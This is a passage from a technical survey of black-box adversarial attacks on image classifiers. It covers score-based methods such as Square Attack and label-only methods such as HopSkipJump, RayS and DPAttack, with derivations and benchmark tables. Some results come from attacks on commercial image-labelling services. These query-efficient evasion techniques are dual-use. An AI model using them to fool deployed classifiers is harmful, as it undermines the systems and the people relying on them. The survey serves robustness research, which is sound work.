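| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Halving the square's area eight times divides the area by 256 and the side length by 16. Four of these halvings come in the first 1,000 iterations, so the attack quickly fixes the coarse pattern and uses most of its iterations to refine detail. Even the largest squares can go in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, whereas a grid of 50-pixel tiles has only 16 complete tiles.

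$p$ is the only setting, so an attacker who can't experiment on the target has little to get wrong. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50, and with every value the attack succeeded on all the images and averaged fewer than 140 queries. These results support treating Square Attack as a universal procedure, although they cover only one network.

Targeted attacks need a different loss. With as many classes as ImageNet has, the highest-scoring competitor in the targeted margin loss may keep changing. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that successive changes then cancel one another, each pushing down a different class. They instead minimise

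$$-f_t(\hat{x}) + \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(\hat{x})},$$

where $f_t$ is the logit of the target class. This is the cross-entropy loss, which equals the negative logarithm of the target's probability and takes all the classes into account at once.

The $l_2$ version needs a different kind of proposal because the limit applies to the total length of the perturbation across the image. Once the perturbation reaches that limit, enlarging it in one place means reducing it elsewhere. The attack picks two random square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to strengthen the other. It does this by adding a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fades towards the edges, since effective $l_2$ perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places. It also reuses any length lost to clipping, so the perturbation has length exactly $\epsilon$ before the next clipping. The attack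 starts from a 5 by 5 grid of such patterns. On ResNet-50, this version averaged 616 queries. It averaged 650 with a single peak and 1,050 with independent random signs in the pattern, so keeping neighbouring signs the same matters more than having two peaks.

### Why squares of one colour

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed parts of the $l_\infty$ attack one at a time to find out which mattered. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a radius of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. "Scattered" means the attack changed the same number of pixels but picked them at random across the image.

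| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
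| Square | One per channel | Random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version fooled the network on every image, so the versions differed only in how many queries they needed. Using squares and constant signs together cut the average from 401 queries to 73. Constant signs reduced queries by only 15% when the pixels were scattered, but by more than half when they formed a square. The smaller differences are probably real too, since ten runs of the final attack with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

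Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the use of squares by the small filters in a convolutional network's first layer. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so its output can change most where the attack has changed all of those pixels. Because the attacker doesn't know the weights, it is sensible to create as many such positions as possible.

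For a given number of changed pixels, a square has the most positions where a filter fits completely inside the changed area. Suppose the attack changes 36 pixels and the filter is 3 by 3. A 6 by 6 square has 16 such positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle has 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle has 10, and a 2 by 18 rectangle has none. If the 36 pixels are scattered across a large image, there will almost certainly be none either.

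The argument is much stronger against scattered pixels than against rectangles. For 2,500 pixels, a 50 by 50 square has 2,304 such positions and a 25 by 100 rectangle has 2,254. Query counts in the experiment follow a similar pattern, averaging 339 for scattered pixels, 93 for rectangles and 73 for squares. The gap between rectangles and squares may not be due to shape alone, because the rectangles had random side lengths and matched the square's area only on average. Some were much smaller or larger.

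The filter argument also doesn't explain why the signs should be constant within a square. A filter's output changes most when the sign of each pixel's change matches the sign of the weight applied to it. An edge-detecting filter has positive and negative weights that roughly cancel, so it barely responds to the inside of a uniformly coloured square.

The better explanation for constant signs is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which Bandits also uses. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pixel of a 50 by 50 square in one channel. A constant sign makes all 2,500 changes push the loss in the same direction, whereas independent signs mostly cancel, leaving a net effect of about 40 changes. This advantage grows with the side length of the square. Real gradients vary over areas that large, which is probably why constant signs saved only about half of the queries.

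Both explanations concern images, and the one for the squares also concerns convolutional networks. Neither depends on the weights of a particular network, so they give some reason to expect the attack to work across convolutional architectures, but less reason to expect it to work on a vision transformer.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a form of random search converges. They consider a loss $g$ whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$, and random updates $\delta_t$ that average to zero and satisfy two conditions:

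$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \leq \gamma_t^2 C, \qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \geq \tilde{C}\gamma_t\|v\|_2 \ \text{ for every direction } v.$$

The first condition limits the length of the updates, with $\gamma_t$ as the step size. The second requires them to overlap, on average, with every possible direction, so that the search can't miss the gradient whichever way it points. Let $G_T$ be the smallest expected length of the gradient over $T$ steps of size $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, and let $D$ be the expected total fall in the loss. Then

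$$G_T \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left(\frac{2D}{\gamma\tilde{C}} + \frac{\gamma C M}{\tilde{C}}\right).$$

At some point in a search of $T$ steps, the expected length of the gradient falls below a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The theorem doesn't apply to the attack people use in practice. It assumes a smooth loss, but many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which has a kink at zero. It also assumes that the search can move anywhere, whereas the attack clips every candidate to the permitted cube.

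The second condition can also fail when the sign is constant across a square. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 like a chessboard, any 2 by 2 square covers two of each, so a change with a constant sign has an inner product of zero with the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the condition holds when every pixel in the square has an independent sign. Although that variant has better theoretical support, it averaged 153 queries instead of 73.

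Even this variant doesn't fully fit the theorem, because its step sizes can't shrink indefinitely. The last squares on a 224-pixel image are still 3 pixels wide however large the budget, and every change is still $2\epsilon$ before clipping. Finally, the network may still classify the image correctly at a point where the gradient is zero. The theorem makes it plausible that random search improves the loss, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the attack success rate.

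### The best square size depends on the budget

Square Attack stretches or compresses its schedule to fit the query budget, because the schedule for 10,000 queries isn't the best one for 500. The halvings always come after the same fractions of the budget, so the attacker has to choose the budget before starting. An attack that stops after 500 of 5,000 planned queries proposes different squares from one planned for 500.

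Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared this schedule with the one in AutoAttack, a suite of attacks for testing defended models. On the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the original schedule starts with squares 18 pixels wide and finishes with single pixels, whatever the query budget. AutoAttack starts with squares 29 pixels wide and doesn't compress its schedule to fit the budget. Its squares are still 10 pixels wide after 500 queries and 4 pixels wide after 5,000.

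They then replaced the schedule with a small neural network that chooses the size of each square during the attack. The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Its inputs are the number of queries used so far and a running average of how often proposals lowered the loss, weighted towards newer ones. A second network of the same size chooses among the eight colours based on the recent success rate of each. It gives every colour a minimum probability so that the attack keeps testing all of them. The position of the square remains uniformly random.

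Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using 1,000 images and attacks of 1,000 queries. Training required this model's gradients to adjust the two networks so that the next proposal would be more effective. They ignored each proposal's effect on later ones, because gradients passed through hundreds of accept-or-reject decisions would be too noisy. Once trained, the two networks need only the target's scores.

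The table shows the accuracy of another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network after each attack, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 72.3% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 70.6% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Learned | 66.1% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Of the two hand-made schedules, AutoAttack's larger squares do better with 500 queries and the original does better with 5,000. This makes sense, since a single pixel changes the loss very little and an attacker with few queries can't try many of them. The learned version beats both at every budget, but its advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Across 16 such models, it lowered the remaining accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better hand-made schedule with 500 queries,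 3.9 with 1,000, 1.6 with 2,500 and 0.4 with 5,000.

Most of the gain came from choosing the size of the squares. On one model, with 500 queries, the size network alone reduced the remaining accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding the colour network made no difference. With 2,500 queries, the colour network lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 points. Yatsura and colleagues found that the size network shrinks the squares more slowly while proposals keep succeeding. On one target, the colour network chose black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% for an even choice.

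The same two networks also worked on ImageNet without retraining. The biggest improvements were in targeted attacks on undefended networks. After 5,000 queries against ResNet-50, the original attack had failed on 34.4% of all images, compared with 12.1% for the learned version. The original may have been at a disadvantage because its initial square size for targeted attacks came from experiments with a limit of 100,000 queries. The learned version did slightly worse in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, where it left 1.3% of images correctly classified after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.0% for the original.

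The learned version is closer to a universal procedure than a schedule that needs retuning for each budget. It adapts to the image and the target using the results of its own queries, while its weights stay fixed. Training requires full access to one model, but this is a weaker requirement than in a transfer attack, since the attacker uses that model only to train the search, not to generate the perturbation.

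### Searching with a population

SimBA and Square Attack keep one current image, but an attack can instead maintain a population of candidates and combine them. Roith and colleagues tested one such method, consensus-based optimisation (CBO), for black-box attacks, which they call "closed-box". Applied mathematicians had developed CBO for general optimisation problems.

CBO first computes a weighted average of its candidates $x_1, \dots, x_N$, called the consensus point:

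$$c = \frac{\sum_n e^{-\alpha L_n}\, x_n}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha L_n}}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss of candidate $n$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the average favours low losses. With $\alpha = 10$ and three candidates whose losses are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, the weights are 9%, 67% and 24%. When $\alpha$ is zero, all candidates count equally, and when it is very large, only the best one counts. Each candidate then moves towards the consensus point, with random noise added. The noise is larger for candidates further from that point, so the search narrows as the candidates converge. In most experiments, Roith and colleagues used 50 candidates and queried 10 of them at each step.

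CBO is closely related to NES, the gradient estimator of Ilyas and colleagues. In a variant of CBO called consensus hopping, every candidate moves all the way to the consensus point and then receives noise of a fixed size. Each step therefore samples random directions around a single point and averages them, with more weight on directions that lead to low losses. NES does almost the same, but it weights each direction by the loss itself instead of an exponential of the loss.

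Roith and colleagues proved that consensus hopping and NES both take a step along the true gradient, with an error that shrinks faster than the step, if the loss is smooth with a bounded gradient, the noise is suitably small and there are infinitely many samples. Practical attacks use only a few dozen samples, so the proof doesn't cover them. Still, the two methods behaved almost identically in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, averaging 1,833 queries for consensus hopping and 1,823 for NES.

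Full CBO, which keeps its candidates spread out, did better on easy problems. In the same CIFAR-10 test it averaged 494 queries, and all three methods succeeded on every image. In untargeted ImageNet attacks on Inception v3 with coarse perturbations, it averaged 417 queries and NES averaged 1,388, while their failure rates were nearly equal.

In targeted ImageNet attacks on Inception v3, with up to 100,000 queries, CBO failed on 3.5% of images and NES on 1.7%. CBO also used more queries when it succeeded. Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO suits easier attacks, but their results on other networks are mixed. In targeted attacks on VGG-16, CBO averaged fewer queries than NES (3,591 versus 4,662) but failed slightly more often (0.2% versus 0.1%).

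Keeping a population of candidates also helped when the attack could change only one pixel. The loss then jumps irregularly from one position to the next, so a local slope helps little. On VGG-16, CBO succeeded on 11.0% of 1,000 images, NES on 3.1%, and a search that kept a single candidate on 4.8%.

Averaging works less well with squares. If one candidate changes a number by $+\epsilon$ and another changes it by $-\epsilon$, their average lies in between and does not use the full radius. When Roith and colleagues averaged several candidates with a small $\alpha$, the squares faded and the attack weakened.

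Two ways of combining CBO with squares were tested on ResNet-50. In the first, each candidate was a list of 50 squares, and CBO adjusted their sizes and positions. It failed on 9.5% of images. In the second, CBO replaced its usual noise with the random squares of Square Attack and used a larger $\alpha$. It succeeded on every image, with an average of 96 queries, compared with the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for Square Attack. Sharing information among candidates helped, since attacks on Inception v3 took more queries when each candidate searched alone. But switching to random squares made far more difference than using a population, and Square Attack, which keeps only one current image, still needed fewer queries.

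## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the loss becomes a step function when an attacker sees only labels. It is flat except at the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes and the loss jumps, so testing small changes to the original image reveals no slope.

Decision-based attacks usually start from a misclassified image and move it towards the original image. The starting image can be random noise in an untargeted attack, or any photograph of the target class in a targeted one.

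### Finding the boundary by halving

Suppose the original is a photograph of a cat, and the attacker has a noise image at a Euclidean distance of 40 that the model labels as something else. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them. Binary search finds that point by repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change.

| Query | Distance from original | Label | Boundary lies between |
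|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | not cat | 0 and 20 |
| 2 | 10 | cat | 10 and 20 |
| 3 | 15 | not cat | 10 and 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | cat | 12.5 and 15 |
| 5 | 13.75 | not cat | 12.5 and 13.75 |

Each query halves the interval, so an interval of length $D$ and a precision of $\tau$ require

$$n = \lceil \log_2 (D/\tau) \rceil$$

queries. In this example, locating the boundary to within 1 takes 6 queries, to within 0.01 takes 12, and to within 0.00001 takes 22. A single search is cheap even at high precision, but an attack that runs one for every direction it tries soon uses thousands of queries.

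If the label changes more than once along the line, halving finds one of the crossings but not necessarily the nearest. Cheng, Le and colleagues therefore first move outwards from the original in equal steps until the label changes, then search by halving only within the last step. Later searches start from the previous distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points.

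### Distance and success are different measures

A decision-based attack has a misclassified image from the start, so its progress is measured by how much closer that image gets to the original. Square Attack instead searches within a fixed distance of the original, and its image remains correctly classified until the attack succeeds.

For this reason, *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) mainly reports the median distance after a given number of queries. It also reports a success rate, the share of images whose distance has fallen below a chosen threshold. The two measures can rank attacks differently, as these invented results for five images show.

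| Attack | Final distances | Mean | Median | Success at radius 3 | Success at radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 4.8 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 4, 4.5, 4.8, 30, 40 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 0% | 60% |

Attack A has the lower mean distance and attack B has the lower median, and which one has the higher success rate depends on the radius. A median distance of 4.8 means that the attack succeeds on about half of the images at a radius of 4.8, but it can't be converted into a success rate at any other radius.

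### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on networks as large as those trained on ImageNet. Their Boundary Attack repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before, which makes the step a sideways one, and query it.
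3. If the model still misclassifies it, move slightly towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

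On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of good white-box attacks. Its median squared change per input value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the Carlini and Wagner attack. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, whereas DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker can stop much earlier if the change only needs to be too small to see.

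### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Boundary Attack throws away every rejected proposal, although each rejection shows that the boundary lies in that direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections as well. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary they query $B$ nearby points $x_t + \delta u_b$, where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length one. Let $\phi_b$ be 1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{\phi}$ be the average of these answers. The estimate is

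$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar{\phi})\, u_b.$$

This vector approximates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. It is a weighted sum that adds the directions whose probes were misclassified and subtracts the others. Subtracting $\bar{\phi}$ corrects for a starting point slightly to one side of the boundary. If 70 of 100 probes are misclassified, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0.4, so each of the 70 gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the other 30 a weight of −1.4, which gives the two groups equal total influence.

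Each iteration of HopSkipJump has three stages. First, a binary search moves the current image towards the original until it reaches the boundary. Next, the probes give the normal to the boundary at that point. Finally, the attack steps along the normal towards the misclassified region, halving the step until the resulting image is misclassified. The next binary search then usually reaches the boundary closer to the original.

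The binary search has to be very precise. In $d$ dimensions, a random step of length $\delta$ typically moves the point only $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal to the boundary, or $0.0026\,\delta$ for a 224-pixel image. If the current point is much further than that from the boundary, nearly all the probes return the same label and the estimate is useless. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set $\delta$ to $D/d$ and the precision to $D/d^{1.5}$, where $D$ is the current distance, so the search error is no larger than the typical movement. For the same image, this precision is one part in 58 million and takes 26 queries.

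Such probes also work only if the model accepts very fine pixel values. With $D = 40$, each probe changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth, while neighbouring values in an 8-bit image file are 0.004 apart. A service that accepts only such files would round these changes away, so the attacker would need much larger probes.

The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the iteration number, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows about five iterations, and 20,000 allows just over 40. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, if the boundary is smooth, a version of the attack that uses the true gradient converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. That point may be closer to the original than only the boundary points around it. They suspect this is one reason targeted attacks do worse when they start from an arbitrary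 photograph.

### Searching for the shortest ray

Cheng, Le and colleagues turned the problem into one with a smooth objective. Their attack, OPT, searches over directions $\theta$ from the original image instead of over images. For each direction it measures the distance to the boundary:

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : \hat{k}\Big(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \neq y\Big\}.$$

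The predicted label changes abruptly, but the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so the attacker can estimate the distance's gradient from random directions, as NES does with the loss. The method doesn't require the target to be a neural network. Within 30,000 queries, OPT also found adversarial examples for gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient even for someone with full access.

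OPT needs many queries because each value of $g$ takes a binary search and it tries 20 directions per step. On ResNet-50, it reached an average Euclidean distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 6.0 for Boundary Attack after 123,000 and 1.9 for a white-box attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright later compared OPT with the other two attacks with fewer queries, on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. The table gives median Euclidean distances.

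| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump performs best at every query budget. OPT is ahead of Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000, whereas in the paper that introduced OPT, it was ahead at around 125,000. The two papers used different images and different averages, so neither ranking is firmly established.

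Sign-OPT removes most of the binary searches. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 13.7 along the current direction. The attacker tilts the direction slightly to $\theta + hu$ and queries the point at a distance of 13.7 along it. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, and if not, it is further away. One query thus gives the sign of the change in $g$, and the attack averages many signs:

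$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + h u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q.$$

Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods. They also found that HopSkipJump progresses slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT ends with adversarial examples slightly closer to the original inputs.

Their convergence theorem is much weaker than these results. It bounds the expected length of the gradient after $T$ steps by a constant times $\sqrt{d/T} + d/\sqrt{Q}$. Running the attack longer doesn't shrink the last term, and making it small would require $Q$ to grow with the square of $d$. For a 224-pixel image, $d^2$ is about 23 billion, whereas attackers typically use 200 directions per step.

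### Looking ahead along the search path

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, kept Sign-OPT's one-query test and changed how the attack moves. Their attack, ARS-OPT, dates from December 2025. Alongside the current direction $\theta_t$ it keeps a second vector $m_t$, which accumulates earlier updates, and it combines them into a lookahead direction:

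$$\tilde{\theta}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t.$$

ARS-OPT estimates the gradient at this lookahead direction and uses the estimate to update both vectors. The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way to speed up optimisation without a better gradient.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. After 100 steps, those expressions are 0.0001 and 0.046. The proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex, which can't be true of a distance that varies with direction, because $g$ depends only on where $\theta$ points. As you add more and more of a direction $b$ to another direction $a$, the sum turns towards $b$, so $g$ levels off at $g(b)$. A convex function that levels off can never have risen, so $g(a)$ is at least $g(b)$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the reverse,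 so $g$ must be the same in both directions. The theorem is a reason to try the lookahead, but it doesn't describe the attack's speed on a real model.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception v4, a convolutional network, and on a Swin Transformer. The table gives mean Euclidean distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. QEBA is an older attack that estimates the same normal as HopSkipJump, but in a smaller space. "Coarse" means ARS-OPT drew its random directions on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels.

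| Attack | Inception v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.3 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| QEBA | 3.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

The lookahead helped a lot in targeted attacks on Swin but slightly hurt untargeted attacks on Inception v4. The coarse grid cut the distance by 42% to 58% in every case. Like the tiles in Bandits, it works by reducing how many numbers the attack has to search, here from 150,528 or more to 9,408.

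Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the Euclidean distance is below $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, which is 12.3 for a 224×224 image and 16.4 for a 299×299 one. The usual limit in tests of Square Attack is 5, so the success rates are not comparable. Their best untargeted results also rely on surrogate models. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) had already used such models to guide a label-only search.

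### Searching sign directions

Under an $l_\infty$ limit, an attacker can again restrict the search to the corners of the cube. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions whose entries are all 1 or −1 and looks for the one with the smallest distance to the decision boundary, without estimating a gradient.

RayS starts with every sign positive and then flips smaller and smaller blocks of signs, as SignHunter does. However, it keeps a flip when the flip reduces the distance to the decision boundary, rather than when it improves the loss.

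Suppose an image has three numbers, its margin loss is 0.30, and the loss falls at rates of 3, −1 and 2 as each number rises. Along $(1, 1, 1)$ the loss falls at a rate of 4, so it reaches zero at a radius of $0.30/4 = 0.075$. Flipping the first sign makes the loss rise, so the model still predicts "cat" at 0.075, and one query is enough to reject the flip. Flipping only the second sign makes the loss fall at a rate of 6. The model now misclassifies the point at 0.075, and a binary search finds the new radius of 0.05.

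Those binary searches on promising candidates use the most queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of them by comparing two flipped directions at a time. It lowers the radius until only one of the two still fools the model and keeps that direction, without measuring either distance exactly.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) improved the starting direction. Its attack, DPAttack, cuts the image into small blocks and converts each into frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It then draws random noise that is strongest at the frequencies where the image varies most from block to block, converts the noise back into pixels, and keeps only the signs. These steps require no queries to the model. On ResNet-50, the resulting direction reached the boundary at a median radius of 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's all-positive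 start.

DPAttack then refines this pattern by flipping signs, but never splits a run of equal signs. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, this leaves about 11,000 units to search instead of 150,528 numbers. Like ADBA, it compares candidates in pairs, but it keeps good ones that ADBA would discard. The table shows attack success rates against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05. DPAttack set its block size during each attack.

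| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack's better start helps most when few queries are allowed. By 1,000 queries, its lead over ADBA was only 8 images out of 200. On four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%.

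The comparison with HopSkipJump is less convincing. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, the median $l_\infty$ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after the same number of queries, so more than half of the adversarial images were well within a radius of 0.05. Different settings may explain the gap, but the RayS and ADBA figures are a safer basis for judging DPAttack.

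The "theoretical foundations" are several theorems about how well the search direction matches the signs of the true gradient. One shows that the frequency-based starting direction matches more than half of those signs on average, if the strong frequencies in the image are also the ones the model is sensitive to. When Liu and colleagues measured that relationship, the correlation for brightness, the channel that matters most to the models, was 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The attack still works well on ResNet-50, so the theorem doesn't fully explain its success.

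Another theorem shows that refinement by splitting along the starting pattern does at least as well on average as splitting blindly, provided the true signs form coherent blocks and the pattern already agrees with them slightly. Blind halving needs about 17 levels to isolate a single number in a 224×224 RGB image, while a pattern that already follows the true blocks needs very few. For a new target, the attacker can't check in advance whether the starting pattern agrees with the true signs.

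### Reaching a chosen class

A targeted attack has to find inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and these may occupy very little of the input space. Swaminathan and Akgün's *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (May 2025) starts from a photograph of the target class and blends it towards the original image everywhere except along the outlines of objects in the photograph. These outlines help preserve the target label, so smooth areas can change a good deal before the predicted label changes. The attack, called TEA, first blends the whole image and then works on random patches. After 25 failures in a row, it switches to an attack that follows the decision boundary.

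Across four ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, TEA cut the distance to the original by 60% in an average of 251 queries, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack, AHA. This reduction falls short of the usual standard for success. After 500 queries on ResNet-50, the median Euclidean distance was still 46.8, a plainly visible change of typically 31 levels out of 255 in each color value. TEA's early advantage was gone by 10,000 queries, when the boundary-following attack had taken over and the medians were 8.8 for TEA and 8.6 for AHA.

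*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) adapts RayS to targeted attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the original RayS never produced the target class within the perturbation radius in 5,000 queries, because flipping the signs of a few blocks in an all-positive direction rarely leads to one particular class.

GuidedRay subtracts the original image from a reference photograph of the target class and uses the signs of the difference as a search direction. On ImageNet, about 10% of these directions reached the target class at some radius, compared with 0.5% of directions built from photographs of other classes. The attack gets more directions from one reference by adding noise to it, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. It tests each new direction with one query, at the same Euclidean distance from the original image as the altered reference. Once a direction reaches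 the target class, the attack switches to RayS's block flipping.

Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay and the boundary-based attacks the same single reference for each of 1,000 images per dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last two columns show the best competing attack at each budget.

| Dataset | $l_\infty$ radius | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 | Best other, 1,000 | Best other, 5,000 |
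|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.3% | 81.0% | 14.1% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 5.3% | 30.4% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 24.6% | 40.2% | 18.3% | 35.5% |

GuidedRay performs best throughout, but the ImageNet radius is 0.2, four times the usual 0.05, which allows pixel values to change by up to 51 levels out of 255. Even then, most attacks failed. Using more references raised the success rate considerably, to 77.4% on ImageNet with 30 references and 5,000 queries. The main obstacle is therefore finding any direction that leads to the target class.

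### What a label reveals compared with a score

In an untargeted attack, a label query shows only whether the model misclassifies the image. Square Attack uses hardly more information than that from a score, since it only checks whether the loss fell. An attacker with scores can make this check anywhere in the input space, but labels give similar information only at the decision boundary, so a label-only attacker has to reach the boundary first and keep returning to it.

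At the boundary, labels are surprisingly informative. Xu and colleagues derive how well an average of $q$ signs along perpendicular random directions matches the true gradient. The expected squared cosine is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\Big),$$

whereas exact slopes along the same directions would give $q/d$. With 100 directions on a 224-pixel image, the cosine is about 0.021 from signs and 0.026 from slopes. An attacker with labels can make up the difference with 57% more directions. That is 157 queries, fewer than the 200 that NES spends on 100 directions at two queries each, although a binary search adds another 26.

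The larger disadvantage of decision-based attacks is that they start far from the original image and spend most of their queries moving back toward it, while score-based attacks start at the original and need to move only a short way. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median $l_\infty$ distance was 0.057, so fewer than half of the images were within 0.05. At that radius, Square Attack succeeded on every image in an average of 73 queries, and DPAttack, which has a better starting point, did so in an average of 180. The tests used different images, but for untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks on this network, label-only attacks now seem to need only two to three times as many queries as score-based ones.

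The gap is wider in targeted attacks. NES reached a radius of 0.05 on half of its ImageNet images within about 11,550 queries, while HopSkipJump's median distance was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

An advantage of using only labels is that they don't depend on how the scores behave. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a model's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its gradients vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on the distilled models. Boundary Attack still worked, and on MNIST its perturbations were only slightly larger than on an ordinary model. On CIFAR-10 they were about 1.5 times as large, so distillation may have added a little real robustness there, though far less than the gradient attack's failure suggested.

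## Attacks that borrow from other models

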